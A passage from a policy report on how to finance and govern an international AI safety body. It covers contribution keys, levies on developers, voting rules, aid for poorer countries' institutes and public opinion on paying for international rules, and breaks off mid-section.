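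In January 2025 President Trump announced that the United States, the WHO's largest donor, would withdraw. That May, the other members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, about a fifth less than the WHO had first planned. They also raised mandatory dues by 20 percent, which made the organisation somewhat less dependent on donors but could not replace the lost money. In November 2025 the WHO expected to lose almost a quarter of its staff by mid-2026. The United States formally left in January 2026 without paying the roughly $260 million in dues for its last two years as a member.

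It is harder to show that donors change an organisation's decisions. Curl mentions observers who thought the WHO was slow to declare Covid-19 an emergency because it feared losing Chinese contributions. But China's voluntary contributions were small at the time, and the WHO's dependence on Chinese officials for information and access is at least as good an explanation.

When donors earmark money, restricting it to a stated purpose, staff have to raise the money and report to each donor, and donors can exclude countries they have placed under sanctions. According to Curl, the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas proposes requiring a minimum number of donors for each project, limiting the share any one donor may provide, and defining the acceptable restrictions in advance. Under such rules, a donor could reserve its money for vaccines in general, but not for vaccines made in its own country.

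For an AI body, these rules should cover companies as well as governments. A developer could offer free computing power or access to its models, which would save the body a lot of money but could make evaluators reluctant to criticise the developer. The body might have to accept model access, since it could not test closed models otherwise, but it should publish the terms and refuse cash from any company it evaluates.

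As a partial solution, ICAO asks members to contribute CAD 10.5 million over three years, without earmarks, to its new Strategic Fund, and suggests an amount for each member in proportion to its assessed contribution. Payment is still voluntary, so the fund is better suited to additional work than to inspectors' salaries.

### Dividing $300 million between countries

A contribution key is the formula that divides a budget among its payers. The UN's key starts from gross national income, averaged over three and six years, and reduces the shares owed by countries with heavy debts or low income per person. The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) then applies a minimum of 0.001 percent, a maximum of 0.01 percent for the least developed countries and a ceiling of 22 percent for any member, which only the United States reaches. China's rate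 is 20.004 percent, up from the 15.25 percent that the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* gives for 2024.

The IAEA adapts this key by charging its largest payer a base rate of 25 percent and dividing the cost of inspections separately from the rest of its budget. The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) puts the cost of inspections at €172.4 million for 2026. The agency has long "shielded" many members from part of this cost, and a smaller group of "unshielded" states, now 32, has covered the difference. Members began to phase out this relief in 2006. The last group to receive it now pays 88 percent of its normal share, so the separate scale matters much less now.

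The IMO charges its members mainly by the tonnage of the ships that fly their flag. In 2025 Liberia owed £5.5 million of the organisation's £37.5 million budget, according to Maritimafrica's *Liberia Settles Fully it 2025 IMO Dues*. At its UN scale rate of 0.001 percent, it would have owed £375. Liberia can afford the larger sum because shipowners all over the world pay to register their ships there. The IMO's members collected part of their dues from the industry, and they pay reliably. IMO's *Financial Report and Audited Financial Statements* gives a collection rate of 99.1 percent for 2025.

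Curl cites the IMO as a good example of linking contributions to benefits. Hemmings, in *And we want the IMO to solve climate change?*, objects to basing its funding and governance on tonnage. The six largest flag states have more than half of the world's tonnage but only 0.5 percent of its economic output, and he argues that this hampers the organisation's response to climate change.

The closest AI equivalent of tonnage is computing capacity. In March 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the performance of known AI supercomputers and China had about 15 percent, according to a dataset by the research group Epoch AI. These shares are rough because the dataset covered only a fraction of the world's AI chips and is already old for this field. The table's shares for Germany (1 percent) and Kenya (0.01 percent) are invented. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

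| Payer | UN scale | Computing capacity | Computing capacity, with a 22 percent ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 66.0 | 225.0 | 66.0 |
| China | 60.0 | 45.0 | 66.0 |
| Germany | 17.1 | 3.0 | 16.8 |
| Kenya | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| All other states | 156.8 | 27.0 | 151.0 |

Charging by computing capacity would more than triple the American contribution and reduce almost everyone else's. This is partly justified because American companies earn most of the profits and create many of the risks. But the US government could easily decide that $225 million a year was too much to pay for foreign oversight of its industry.

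A ceiling would solve this problem but remove most of the reason for using the new key. If the United States paid no more than 22 percent, the other countries would have to divide the remaining $234 million by their own shares of computing capacity. China would owe $140 million, so it would need the ceiling too. With both countries at the ceiling, Germany would pay almost exactly what it pays on the UN scale, and Kenya would pay 50 percent more than it does on that scale.

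Computing capacity is also hard to assign to a country. If an American company runs a data centre in Norway, a key based on location would make Norway pay for chips it neither owns nor controls. A key based on ownership would require information that companies and armed forces keep secret. The payments themselves would give governments little reason to cheat, because an extra 1 percent of the world's capacity would add only $3 million to a country's bill, though it would cost billions to build.

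As a compromise based on how the IAEA divides its budget, states could share testing costs by computing capacity and all other costs by the UN scale. If testing cost $200 million and everything else cost $100 million, the United States would pay $172 million, China $50 million, Germany $7.7 million and Kenya $57,000. But the United States would still provide more than half the money. The ordinary UN scale looks like the safer choice, because governments already accept it and it does not leave the body dependent on one member for most of its income.

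### Charging the companies

Several organisations earn part of their income. In 2025 the IMO received £17.97 million from publications, catering and other commercial activity. The ITU, which allocates radio frequencies and satellite orbits, budgeted for about a fifth of its revenue in 2024 and 2025 to come from publications, filing fees and similar charges. ICAO expects CAD 8.9 million a year from the surplus of its commercial fund. If the surplus falls short, ICAO will first use its reserves and then ask member states to pay the difference.

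Curl suggests that an AI body could charge for audits. If states required 45 developers to pay about $200,000 each, the fees would raise $9 million a year, or 3 percent of the $300 million budget. That fee is plausible for a simple inspection. The OPCW's 2026 verification budget, divided by the 210 industrial inspections it plans, comes to about €158,000 each, and that budget also pays for other work. Testing a frontier model for weeks would cost far more. Covering the full $300 million would require an average fee of about $6.7 million, which the largest developers could easily afford but some smaller ones could not.

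Fees can also make an inspector dependent on the companies it inspects. If developers could choose between auditors, each auditor would have a reason to be lenient to keep its customers. A compulsory fee at a fixed rate avoids this if the developer pays the same amount whether it passes or fails. The ECB can charge banks supervisory fees this way only because they need its permission to operate.

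A levy could raise more than audit fees. The IOPC Funds (2025), which compensate victims of oil spills from tankers, show that a treaty can charge companies directly. Any company that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a member state in a year must contribute. An AI treaty could similarly charge every company that trained a model above an agreed threshold. The precedent is limited, though, because the United States never joined the main oil fund and runs its own, and China's membership covers only Hong Kong.

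A small levy on frontier developers' revenue would be enough to pay for the AI body. If their AI revenue totals $100 billion a year, which is an assumption, a levy of 0.1 percent would raise $100 million, and a levy of 0.3 percent would raise $300 million, enough to pay for the whole body.

| Assumed annual AI revenue of all frontier developers | Raised by a 0.1 percent levy | Rate needed to raise $300 million |
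|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $50 million | 0.6 percent |
| $100 billion | $100 million | 0.3 percent |
| $200 billion | $200 million | 0.15 percent |

Most private developers do not publish audited accounts. The revenue figures in the press usually come from company statements or leaks, and many are "annualised", meaning a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. A levy would need audited figures and a rule for separating AI from a company's other business, and that separation would be especially hard for Google or Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to publish audited accounts after their planned share sales.

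Charging developers a fixed percentage of their revenue would create another conflict of interest. The body's income would grow with the industry, so advising a slowdown would mean advising a cut in its own budget. Members could avoid this by setting the body's budget first and then dividing it among developers according to their revenue. In a slowdown, developers would pay a higher percentage of their revenue and the body's budget would stay the same.

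Governments would still have to collect the levy. Most of the money would come from American companies, and Congress would have to approve a charge on them. Other countries could tax only the revenue from their own markets. If those markets provided 30 percent of the assumed $100 billion, a 0.3 percent levy would raise $90 million. The United States might retaliate, as it did when Canada taxed digital companies. It also led the opposition to the IMO's charge on shipping emissions. In April 2026 Liberia, Argentina and Panama proposed a different emissions plan, according to The Maritime Executive's *Liberia Tables a Pragmatic Net Zero Proposal for the IMO* (2026).

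A levy is therefore best added later. If the body depended on it from the start, one hostile vote in Congress could prevent the body from opening.

### Should those who pay more have more votes?

In the UN General Assembly each country has one vote, and a two-thirds majority can approve the budget. The 129 members with the lowest contributions, just enough for that majority, together pay about 1.7 percent of the regular budget. In an AI body with the same voting rules and contribution shares, they could vote to spend $300 million while paying about $5 million of it. The UN usually decides its budget by consensus, partly because the largest payers would not accept being outvoted.

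The International Monetary Fund ties votes to financial contributions. The United States has about 16.5 percent of the votes, and the most important decisions need 85 percent, so it can block them alone. If an AI body gave votes in proportion to computing capacity, the United States could win every ordinary vote alone. Other countries would see little reason to join, and few people would trust a report that cleared an American model.

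Contributions can also depend on a member's power within the body. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto a peacekeeping mission, and they pay a larger share of peacekeeping costs than of the regular UN budget. According to the United Nations, the American share for 2025 is 26.16 percent for peacekeeping and 22 percent for the regular budget, and the Chinese share is 23.79 percent and 20 percent. If the United States and China insisted on special rights in an AI body, the other members could ask them for a similar surcharge.

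The IMO does not tie votes to financial contributions. Liberia, Panama, the Marshall Islands, Malta, the Bahamas, Greece and Japan together have about 58 percent of the world's tonnage, but each has only one vote on amendments to the treaty on pollution from ships (Shipping Australia, 2025). CERN also gives each member one vote regardless of its contribution. Curl recommends considering one vote per member for an AI body so that developing countries have a say.

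Large payers can accept equal votes more easily when they have some protection against rising costs. The Global Environment Facility, which funds environmental projects in developing countries, gives its donors such protection. If its council cannot reach consensus, a decision needs the support of 60 percent of participating countries and of donors that provide 60 percent of contributions. An AI body could use the same double majority for its budget. On the UN scale, the United States and China together pay 42 percent, so they could block a budget jointly but not alone. If states paid by computing capacity instead, the United States alone could block every budget.

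Technical findings should be outside this system. Members could vote on how many models the body tests in a year, but not on whether a particular model passed. They should also approve the budget for several years at a time, so that a government that disliked one report would have to wait before it could cut the body's funding.

### If the largest payer leaves

An organisation can survive the loss of its largest payer if it has time to adjust. The United States paid 22 percent of the regular budget of UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, until 2011, when it stopped because UNESCO had admitted Palestine. UNESCO froze hiring, cut programmes and found other donors. The United States rejoined in 2023 but announced in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of December 2026. This exit should do less damage because by 2025 the United States provided about 8 percent of UNESCO's total budget.

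A long notice period gives only limited protection against losing a large payer. The United States had promised to give the WHO a year's notice and pay its dues before leaving. It gave the notice but left without paying what it owed. An AI body should therefore keep enough money in reserve to replace its largest payer for a year. On the UN scale this would be $66 million, which members could build up over three years by paying about 7 percent extra each year. The body would then have a year to cut costs or agree on new contributions.

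The remaining members could cover the gap fairly easily if only the United States left. China's annual payment would rise from $60 million to $77 million, Germany's from $17.1 million to $21.9 million and Kenya's from $111,000 to $142,000. China might also gain influence as the new largest payer, which would worry the American allies that stayed. The ceiling on any one member's share would need to rise or disappear, because China would be paying almost 26 percent of the total. Even a 25 percent ceiling, like the one at UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, would be slightly too low. If states had been paying according to their computing capacity, the remaining members would have to quadruple their contributions.

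A body with neither the United States nor China would be much harder to finance. The twenty countries that signed the September Call have a combined UN rate of 17.9 percent. If they funded a $300 million body by themselves, Germany would have to contribute about $96 million a year and Kenya about $620,000. At their normal UN rates, the twenty would raise about $54 million, which is close to the bottom of Curl's range for enforcing standards. That would cover common test methods, incident reports and a small audit team, with national institutes doing most of the testing.

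## Should richer countries finance the institutes of poorer ones?

A treaty could require every member to report serious AI incidents, inspect large data centres and act on warnings from abroad. A government without specialists could sign it but be unable to do any of this. Even EU members have struggled with easier duties, such as naming a contact point for the AI Act on time. Under jurisdictional certification, a poorer state could lose its certificate, and some of its trade, because of a failure it could not afford to prevent.

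Richer countries also have selfish reasons to help. If someone steals a dangerous model from a badly guarded data centre, people in any country may suffer, and other countries can't learn from an incident that nobody reports. These reasons justify paying for security, reporting and testing. They are a much weaker case for funding general help with using AI in farming or schools, though that may be worth funding on other grounds.

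### How many countries need a full institute?

A state that hosts frontier developers needs an institute that can test the most capable models itself. A few other states should be able to repeat the most important tests. Most countries need results they can trust and a few people who can interpret them.

Some testing still has to be local. Leading speech-recognition systems have error rates below 6 percent in English but above 60 percent in Yoruba, a West African language, according to Gates Foundation figures in Khaleej Times' *61% of the world's venture capital now goes to AI* (2026). A model's safeguards could also be weaker in some languages, which is one reason Komaitis wants local testing. Finding such weaknesses depends more on people who speak the language than on a large computing centre.

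Poorer countries could save money by sharing laboratories. Suppose, as an invented example, that 120 lower-income countries join a treaty. Giving each a full institute at $25 million a year would cost $3 billion a year. Six regional laboratories at the same price, plus a small office in each country for $500,000, would cost $210 million, or 7 percent as much. The offices would report incidents, receive warnings, organise tests in local languages and advise their governments on foreign test results. A country that later attracted large data centres would also need inspectors.

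### Four ways to pay

| Method | What richer countries pay for | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional grants | An office's budget, in stages, if it meets agreed targets | Building a national office | Targets can reward paperwork |
| Shared regional laboratories | Staff and computing that several countries use | Expensive tests | Members must agree on a host |
| Seconded experts | Specialists on loan from an existing institute | A quick start | Few specialists to lend |
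| Reimbursement | The extra cost of obeying a rule | Duties with a measurable cost | Disputes over which costs are extra |

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, the best-known user of conditional grants, has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002 and ties its payments to targets. Choosing a good target is harder for AI. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) praises a German training programme for officials because over 87 percent of its graduates "implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". But one official can hardly implement a national strategy, and many countries have strategies but no one who can test a model. A test of practical skills would be a better target. For example, donors could pay the second half of a grant once the institute had found faults planted in a practice model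 and passed on a trial warning within a day.

Grants also need to last long enough to build an institution. According to a white paper described in Khaleej Times, that takes a decade, while most grants last one to three years.

There is a precedent for shared laboratories: the Caribbean Public Health Agency runs a reference laboratory for 26 members, many of them too small to have their own. At the Barbados summit in November 2026, participants proposed regional pools of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Such a pool would help a shared laboratory test open models. The laboratory would also need access agreements to test closed models, which developers keep on their own servers. A laboratory representing twenty countries would have a better chance of getting these agreements than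 each country would alone.

Choosing a host can delay a shared laboratory even when money is available. The executive committee of the Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries protect the ozone layer, set aside $9.25 million for three pilot projects in regional air monitoring. But the Ozone Secretariat reported that in November 2026 governments could not agree on how additional monitoring stations would operate in their host countries. An AI treaty should therefore specify a host's duties, including visas for foreign staff and protection of their data, before members choose a site.

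Seconded experts can start work within months. Since 1998 the EU's Twinning programme has sent civil servants from member states to work inside the administrations of countries that hope to join. But even UK AISI would lose almost a tenth of its technical staff if it lent ten people. It may be cheaper to bring staff from poorer countries to London or Singapore for a year, but some would then take better-paid jobs at AI companies instead of going home.

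### Reimbursing the cost of compliance

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires countries to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. China and India stayed out until richer countries agreed in 1990 to pay developing countries' extra costs through the Multilateral Fund. The treaty now states that developing countries' ability to comply depends on this money. If a country reports that it cannot comply because the funding is inadequate, the other members cannot start a case against it until they have met to discuss the problem.

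The Fund pays "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra amount a company spends because of the treaty. A UN agency or the World Bank usually helps the country draw up a project. The Fund's staff check the price, and its executive committee approves the grant. The Fund deducts any savings the new equipment brings and generally does not pay for the share of a factory that belongs to owners in a developed country. Malaysia, for example, is receiving $10.19 million to convert three companies to less harmful refrigerants, support equipment servicing and improve enforcement, according to The Sun (Malaysia) (2025).

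The Fund sometimes has to pay for the same company to convert twice. Many manufacturers replaced ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, greenhouse gases that the Kigali Amendment of 2016 requires countries to cut. UNEP, the UN's environment programme, says companies that had already converted can receive money for a second conversion on the same terms as a first. AI equipment goes out of date much faster, so an AI fund would face repeat claims within a few years.

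Seven developing and seven developed countries sit on the executive committee. It normally decides by consensus. A vote would require two thirds of the members and a majority of each group, so neither donors nor recipients can decide alone.

According to the Multilateral Fund, governments set its budget every three years, after an expert panel estimates what developing countries need. Developed countries then split the contributions using an adapted UN scale. The budget grew from $160 million for the first three years to $965 million for 2024 to 2026. New contributions made up $525.6 million of the 2024 to 2026 budget, and most of the rest came from contributions due for the previous period, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

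In November 2026, governments agreed on a budget of $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $360 million in new contributions. The total is almost a third less than the previous $965 million. The expert panel had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. Slow spending probably contributed to the cut. Approvals in 2025 were $138.2 million, less than half of one year's share of the $965 million, according to Multilateral Fund's *2025* (2025). The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already criticised the underspending as a missed opportunity in its *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025).

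The Fund has still achieved a great deal. The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports 10,584 approved projects in 144 countries by June 2026, 86 percent of them complete. Recipients have stopped producing and using about 510,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals, weighted by how harmful each is. Almost all countries have also met their first targets under the Kigali Amendment, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

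It is harder to say how much of this success the money caused. The Fund claims to have avoided greenhouse gas emissions for 7 cents per tonne, but this figure seems to credit it with everything developing countries avoided. Other factors may also have contributed, since the treaty banned trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and substitutes became cheaper. IGSD (2023), an environmental research group, attributes the treaty's success largely to the Fund. China and India refused to join without the money, which supports this view.

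Payment did not guarantee compliance. The Multilateral Fund had paid China to end production of CFC-11, a banned chemical, but in 2018 scientists reported that emissions were rising again. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Atmospheric measurements exposed the problem, and emissions then fell. Secret AI training leaves no such trace in the atmosphere, so an AI fund would need auditors.

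Reimbursement would work best for AI duties that resemble a factory conversion, such as guarding a data centre. Suppose a new rule makes a Kenyan data centre spend $4 million on security. It would have spent $1 million anyway and will save $500,000 on insurance, so the extra cost is $2.5 million. If an American company owns 60 percent of the centre, the fund pays the other 40 percent of that cost, or $1 million. Reimbursement is less useful for a new national office, which might not exist without the treaty. Its whole budget would then count as an extra cost, and a grant would be simpler.

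Reimbursing an institute's costs is also safer than paying it a generous price for results. Under a UN carbon market, companies could sell credits for destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from refrigerant production. In 2007 the researcher Michael Wara estimated that the credits would cost buyers up to €4.7 billion, while destroying the gas would cost less than €100 million. Some factories seem to have produced more waste gas to earn more credits.

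### The UN's proposed fund

The United Nations' 2025 report proposed a Global Fund for AI with $1 billion to $3 billion for its first two to four years. The report divided countries into five tiers, from those with almost no AI capacity to those developing leading models. The fund would start with the lowest tier and give each country a minimum of computing power, data, skills and usable models, and a national strategy. In 2024, 59 percent of UN members and 84 percent of the least developed countries had no such strategy.

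Governments and foundations would provide most of the money, all of it voluntarily. The report also suggests several less usual sources:

- Large technology companies could donate 0.01 to 0.05 percent of the value of relevant transactions. Even at the higher rate, they would need $2 trillion of transactions to raise $1 billion. The report compares this with the airline ticket charge that has raised over $2.5 billion for the health agency Unitaid since 2006, but some governments made that charge compulsory.
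- Governments could pledge money over many years and let the fund sell bonds against their pledges. Donors to the vaccine alliance Gavi have done this with legally binding pledges lasting 10 to 20 years. The bonds bring spending forward but do not add to what donors give.
- Creditors could cancel a poor country's debt if it invested an equivalent sum in AI. This would help only if the country had been likely to repay the debt.
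- Development banks could add loans to the fund's grants. Private investors would probably come later, because the report expects little profit in countries that still lack the minimum capacity.

The report also proposes a platform where donors could coordinate their plans and a service that would match countries with offers of training or computing power.

Most of the fund's money would help countries use and develop AI. Knowledgeable regulators are part of the minimum capacity, but testing frontier models is not a main purpose. Safety offices would therefore need a separate account in the fund to avoid competing with hospitals and schools for money.

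States have done little so far. In February 2026 Guterres asked for $3 billion, which he said was less than 1 percent of one large technology company's annual revenue (Mediafax, *Secretarul general al ONU solicită 3 miliarde*). In July the president of the General Assembly said that the fund would not be set up before September and that it was too early to discuss figures (Donmez 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). In mid-September Guterres was still calling for the fund (dpa-AFX, *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI*). A large American contribution seems unlikely, since a White House adviser told the Security Council in September that talks on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation 2026, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*).

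Voluntary climate funds give a fair idea of what to expect from voluntary funding for poorer countries' institutes. Climate Funds Update (2026) counts $817 million in pledges to the fund that compensates developing countries for climate damage, but only $16 million in new pledges in 2025. Developing countries have requested $2.8 billion from that fund, according to Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B*. IIED's *Putting pledges into practice* reports that the Adaptation Fund has missed its target of $300 million a year since 2022, and received pledges of only $134.9 million at the 2025 climate summit. Pledges to the Global Environment Facility fell to $3.9 billion in 2026, compared with a previous budget of $5.33 billion, according to Down To Earth's *The world has spent 35 years funding biodiversity* (2026). Assessed contributions have kept money coming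 to the Multilateral Fund for 35 years, although they did not prevent a cut there either.

### What the EU and Germany show about lasting transfers

The EU has moved money from richer to poorer members for decades with a budget of about 1 percent of their combined national income. Roughly two thirds of the revenue comes from member states in proportion to their national income. The rest comes mainly from customs duties, a share of value-added tax and a charge on unrecycled plastic packaging. Governments set spending limits for seven years at a time. If they miss the deadline for new limits, the old ones continue. An AI fund could copy this rule so that one government could not stop all payments by refusing to agree to new limits.

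Every EU member can veto the budget limits, and negotiations focus on net balances, the difference between what a country pays in and what it gets back. This measure leaves out gains from trade and from other countries' spending, but it is easy to put in a headline. Britain won a rebate in 1984 that returned 66 percent of its net payment. The other members had to cover the cost, and Germany, the Netherlands, Austria and Sweden later won discounts on their share of it. Britain has left the EU, but those four and Denmark together still pay about €7.6 billion a year less than they would under the normal formula.

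In 2020, during the pandemic, members went further and agreed to borrow €750 billion together. The original plan included €500 billion in grants. Several richer governments objected, so the final agreement reduced them to €390 billion, with loans for the rest, and raised the rebates for four countries. Members have until 2058 to repay the debt for the grants, but they have not agreed on most of the new revenue they hoped to use. The borrowing was supposed to be exceptional, but in December 2025 EU leaders agreed to borrow another €90 billion for Ukraine and exempted Hungary, Slovakia and Czechia from the cost. Investors lend on these terms because member states guarantee the EU budget. A new AI body would have no such guarantee unless governments made binding pledges.

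The same disputes have returned in the negotiation over the budget for 2028 to 2034. In July 2025 the Commission proposed almost €2 trillion, or 1.26 percent of national income, including 0.11 percent to repay the pandemic debt. It wants to end the rebates, tie more of the money to reforms and raise new revenue, including a charge on large companies. Germany immediately rejected the size of the increase and the company charge. Leaders set a target of agreeing by the end of 2026.

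Transfers cause disputes even within one nation. Germany's constitution requires its richer states to share revenue with poorer ones, and in 2024 they gave up about €18.7 billion. Bavaria, which received money until the late 1980s, contributed more than half and has challenged the system in the Constitutional Court more than once, most recently in 2023. In 1999 the court told the legislature to fix general criteria before calculating who would pay. An AI fund should also settle its criteria first, because governments find it easier to agree on a fair formula before they know what they will owe. A German reform that took effect in 2020 eased the conflict for a time, mainly because the federal government added almost €10 billion a year, but an international body has no higher government that could do this.

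### Three objections to transfers

Recipients may spend less of their own money when foreign money arrives. In 2010 Chunling Lu and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* that each dollar of health aid to a government reduced its own health spending by 43 cents to $1.14. Rajaie Batniji and Eran Bendavid later found that the result depended heavily on a few unusual observations, so the size of the effect is uncertain. There is also some contrary evidence. According to Zawya's *United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) secures funding for 43 projects*, Brazilian companies in one Multilateral Fund project are paying for further conversions themselves, but that claim comes from the agency that runs the project.

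If a country has no budget for AI testing, foreign funding cannot at first lead it to cut one. The danger is that it will keep relying on donors once it can afford to pay. A matching rule would reduce this danger by requiring the government to pay a growing share of its institute's costs, perhaps 10 percent in the first year and half after ten years. American states similarly pay part of the cost of their federally supported air pollution programmes.

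Donors may also use grants to buy influence. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a developing country rose by 59 percent while the country held a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. A donor could similarly reward governments that supported its position on AI standards. Companies could do the same, since the UN's report suggests they might provide cheap services "in exchange for access to emerging markets and talent pools".

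The best protection is to pool the money, distribute it by a published formula and give donors and recipients equal power, as the Multilateral Fund does. Giving recipients a majority might discourage donors. Developing countries hold 14 of the 26 seats on the board of the climate damage fund, which has attracted little money. However, richer countries may also be giving little because they fear that contributing would amount to admitting legal liability for climate change.

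The last objection is that transfers harden opposition to international cooperation. During the 2016 referendum, campaigners for leaving the EU claimed that Britain sent it £350 million a week. Britain's rebate, a special discount on its contributions, reduced the figure to about £250 million, and some of that came back as spending in Britain. The payments were unpopular despite this discount.

An AI fund could be much smaller than the EU budget. The $210 million in the earlier example would cost people in high-income countries about 15 cents each per year. Voters would also accept the fund more readily if they could see what they got for the money, such as a warning from a laboratory in Nairobi that prevented an attack in Oslo. An end date would help too. Germany's second solidarity pact provided €156 billion for its eastern states from 2005, in payments that shrank over time, and ended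 on schedule in 2019.

An AI fund should set the end date for each country separately, since some will need help for much longer than others. A recipient whose income passed a set level would first lose its grant and later begin to contribute. Some governments may welcome the change. In June 2026 Uzbekistan, which has received money from the Global Environment Facility, announced that it intended to become a donor.

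## Will citizens accept paying for and obeying a body abroad?

A government that joins an AI treaty has to justify to voters both sending money abroad and accepting rules from abroad, and they may dislike either. The money should matter less than the rules because an AI body's budget would be so small, but most research on cross-border payments concerns much larger sums. No such body exists yet, so one can only infer its popularity from surveys about AI regulation in general and from experiments on bailouts, the UN and climate policy.

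### Do people want international AI rules?

Researchers often study such preferences with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between two invented proposals, each with several features picked at random. If people choose international proposals more often than national ones, the international level must be the reason, because the two groups of proposals are otherwise the same on average. People also have to weigh the features against each other, as they would in a real decision.

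Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI at work, in policing and in warfare. Each proposal was meant to strengthen either innovation or people's safety, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally.

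People chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, but they chose international proposals only about 3 points more often than national ones. Both gaps understate the preference in a direct contest, because in about 43 percent of pairs the two proposals matched on the feature being compared, so it could not affect the choice. Where the proposals differed on that feature, international proposals must have beaten national ones about 53 percent of the time, and safety proposals must have beaten innovation ones just over 60 percent of the time.

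Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans showed no clear preference. Support is thus weakest in the two main host states, whose participation matters most. Lundgren and Tallberg see a parallel with trade and environmental policy, where opinion tends to follow a country's competitive position. The American result leaves the US government fairly free to join an AI body or refuse, since neither choice would defy public opinion.

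Left-right ideology made no difference to these preferences. Support for international rules was higher among people who thought their country should help to solve global problems "even if this reduces" its sovereignty. Well-educated people with high incomes and senior jobs did not differ from everyone else in their support, so the results do not fit the usual picture of an internationalist elite and a nationalist public.

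The experiment did not test whether people would pay for an international body or obey it. None of the proposals included a price, mentioned frontier models, or specified whether an international authority could overrule a national government. The preference for international rules was strongest for warfare, where one country's choices most clearly endanger others. One country's choices about frontier models can also endanger others, so support for international rules on them may be somewhat higher than the average suggests. The incidents of 2026 may also have changed opinions. People who saw AI as a risk cared more about safety, but it is unclear whether fear also makes them want international rules.

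Fathom's *AI Governance* (2026), based on the non-profit's spring 2026 survey of Americans, reports that support for international coordination on artificial general intelligence (AGI) "drops sharply" when the question makes clear that the United States would cede control. AGI usually means AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. Fathom first asked people to rate twenty principles for a good future with AI, then added drawbacks to the principles, such as verification "even if it slows innovation", and finally made people choose between principles that could conflict.

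A question that mentions a loss but no matching gain will usually lower support. Americans might answer differently if they also heard that China would accept the same limits. Still, Fathom's result suggests that Americans who don't mind international rules in the abstract may object to losing control. Respondents trusted independent experts and non-profits more than companies, federal agencies or elected officials to ensure safeguards, so a body of technical inspectors might be more popular than one that looked like a world government. Fathom promotes independent verification of AI, which is a reason for some caution about this finding on trust.

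Surveys on climate policy show that people can support substantial international authority, at least in principle. Global Government Forum's *Majority of citizens support development of global climate policy, study finds* (2025) describes surveys in 20 countries in which more than 80 percent of respondents thought climate policy needed to be global. A majority also supported a democratic world assembly on climate change. As described in CNRS News, a magazine of the French national research centre, every adult in the world would have one vote to elect the assembly's members. An AI body would probably answer to governments instead, so its decisions might feel more remote to voters.

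### What Germans thought of the euro bailouts

Some of the best evidence on whether citizens accept paying for other countries comes from the euro crisis, when euro-area governments lent money to members that could no longer borrow at affordable rates. Germany contributed the most. *Preferences for International Redistribution* (Bechtel, Hainmueller and Margalit, 2014) reports an online survey of Germans from January 2012, in which 61 percent opposed the bailouts and about 28 percent supported them.

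In *Policy design and domestic support for international bailouts* (2017), Bechtel, Hainmueller and Margalit also tested whether this opposition depended on the terms. They asked 4,655 Germans to rate eight hypothetical bailout packages each, as if voting in a referendum. Only 23 percent rejected every package, and 2 percent actively supported every one. For the remaining three quarters, the answer depended on what the package contained.

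| Change in the bailout package | Change in opposition, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Germany contributes €418 billion instead of €123 billion | +16 |
| Germany pays 53 percent of the total instead of 19 percent, with its own contribution unchanged | +11 |
| The recipient must cut spending by 15 percent instead of 5 percent | −3 |
| Private investors must accept a loss of 75 percent | +4 |
| An institution with economic expertise endorses the package | Up to −3 |

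The effect of Germany's share is especially relevant to AI. More people objected when other countries paid less, even though Germany paid the same amount in both cases. Voters seem to care about fairness between countries as well as how much their own country pays.

The combined terms made a large difference. More than 80 percent of Germans opposed a very expensive bailout of Greece in which Germany paid over half and the Greek state had to dismiss many of its workers. Just over half opposed a package close to the real one, and less than a third opposed some of the most attractive packages. The rest were not necessarily in favour, since neutral respondents did not count as opponents. Respondents also received no estimate of what would happen without a bailout, and a credible warning might have changed their answers.

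Later experiments on sharing risks within the EU also found that public support depends on the terms. Brian Burgoon and colleagues tested plans for a common unemployment scheme in thirteen EU countries, and support was higher if governments had to offer training to the unemployed. During the pandemic, Roel Beetsma and colleagues tested plans for an emergency EU fund in five countries. People liked the fund more if the money went to health care and if the European Commission monitored how governments spent it.

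### Telling Americans what the UN costs

The United States would probably pay the most for an international AI body, and Americans react badly to hearing that they pay the most. In July 2020, Brutger and Clark ran an experiment with about 1,875 American adults, reported in *At What Cost?* (2021). Everyone read a short description of the goals of either the UN or the World Bank, which lends to developing countries. Some also read how much the United States paid, which in the UN version was around $10 billion a year, roughly a fifth of the UN's budget and more than any other country paid. Others read about American influence, such as the country's veto in the Security Council.

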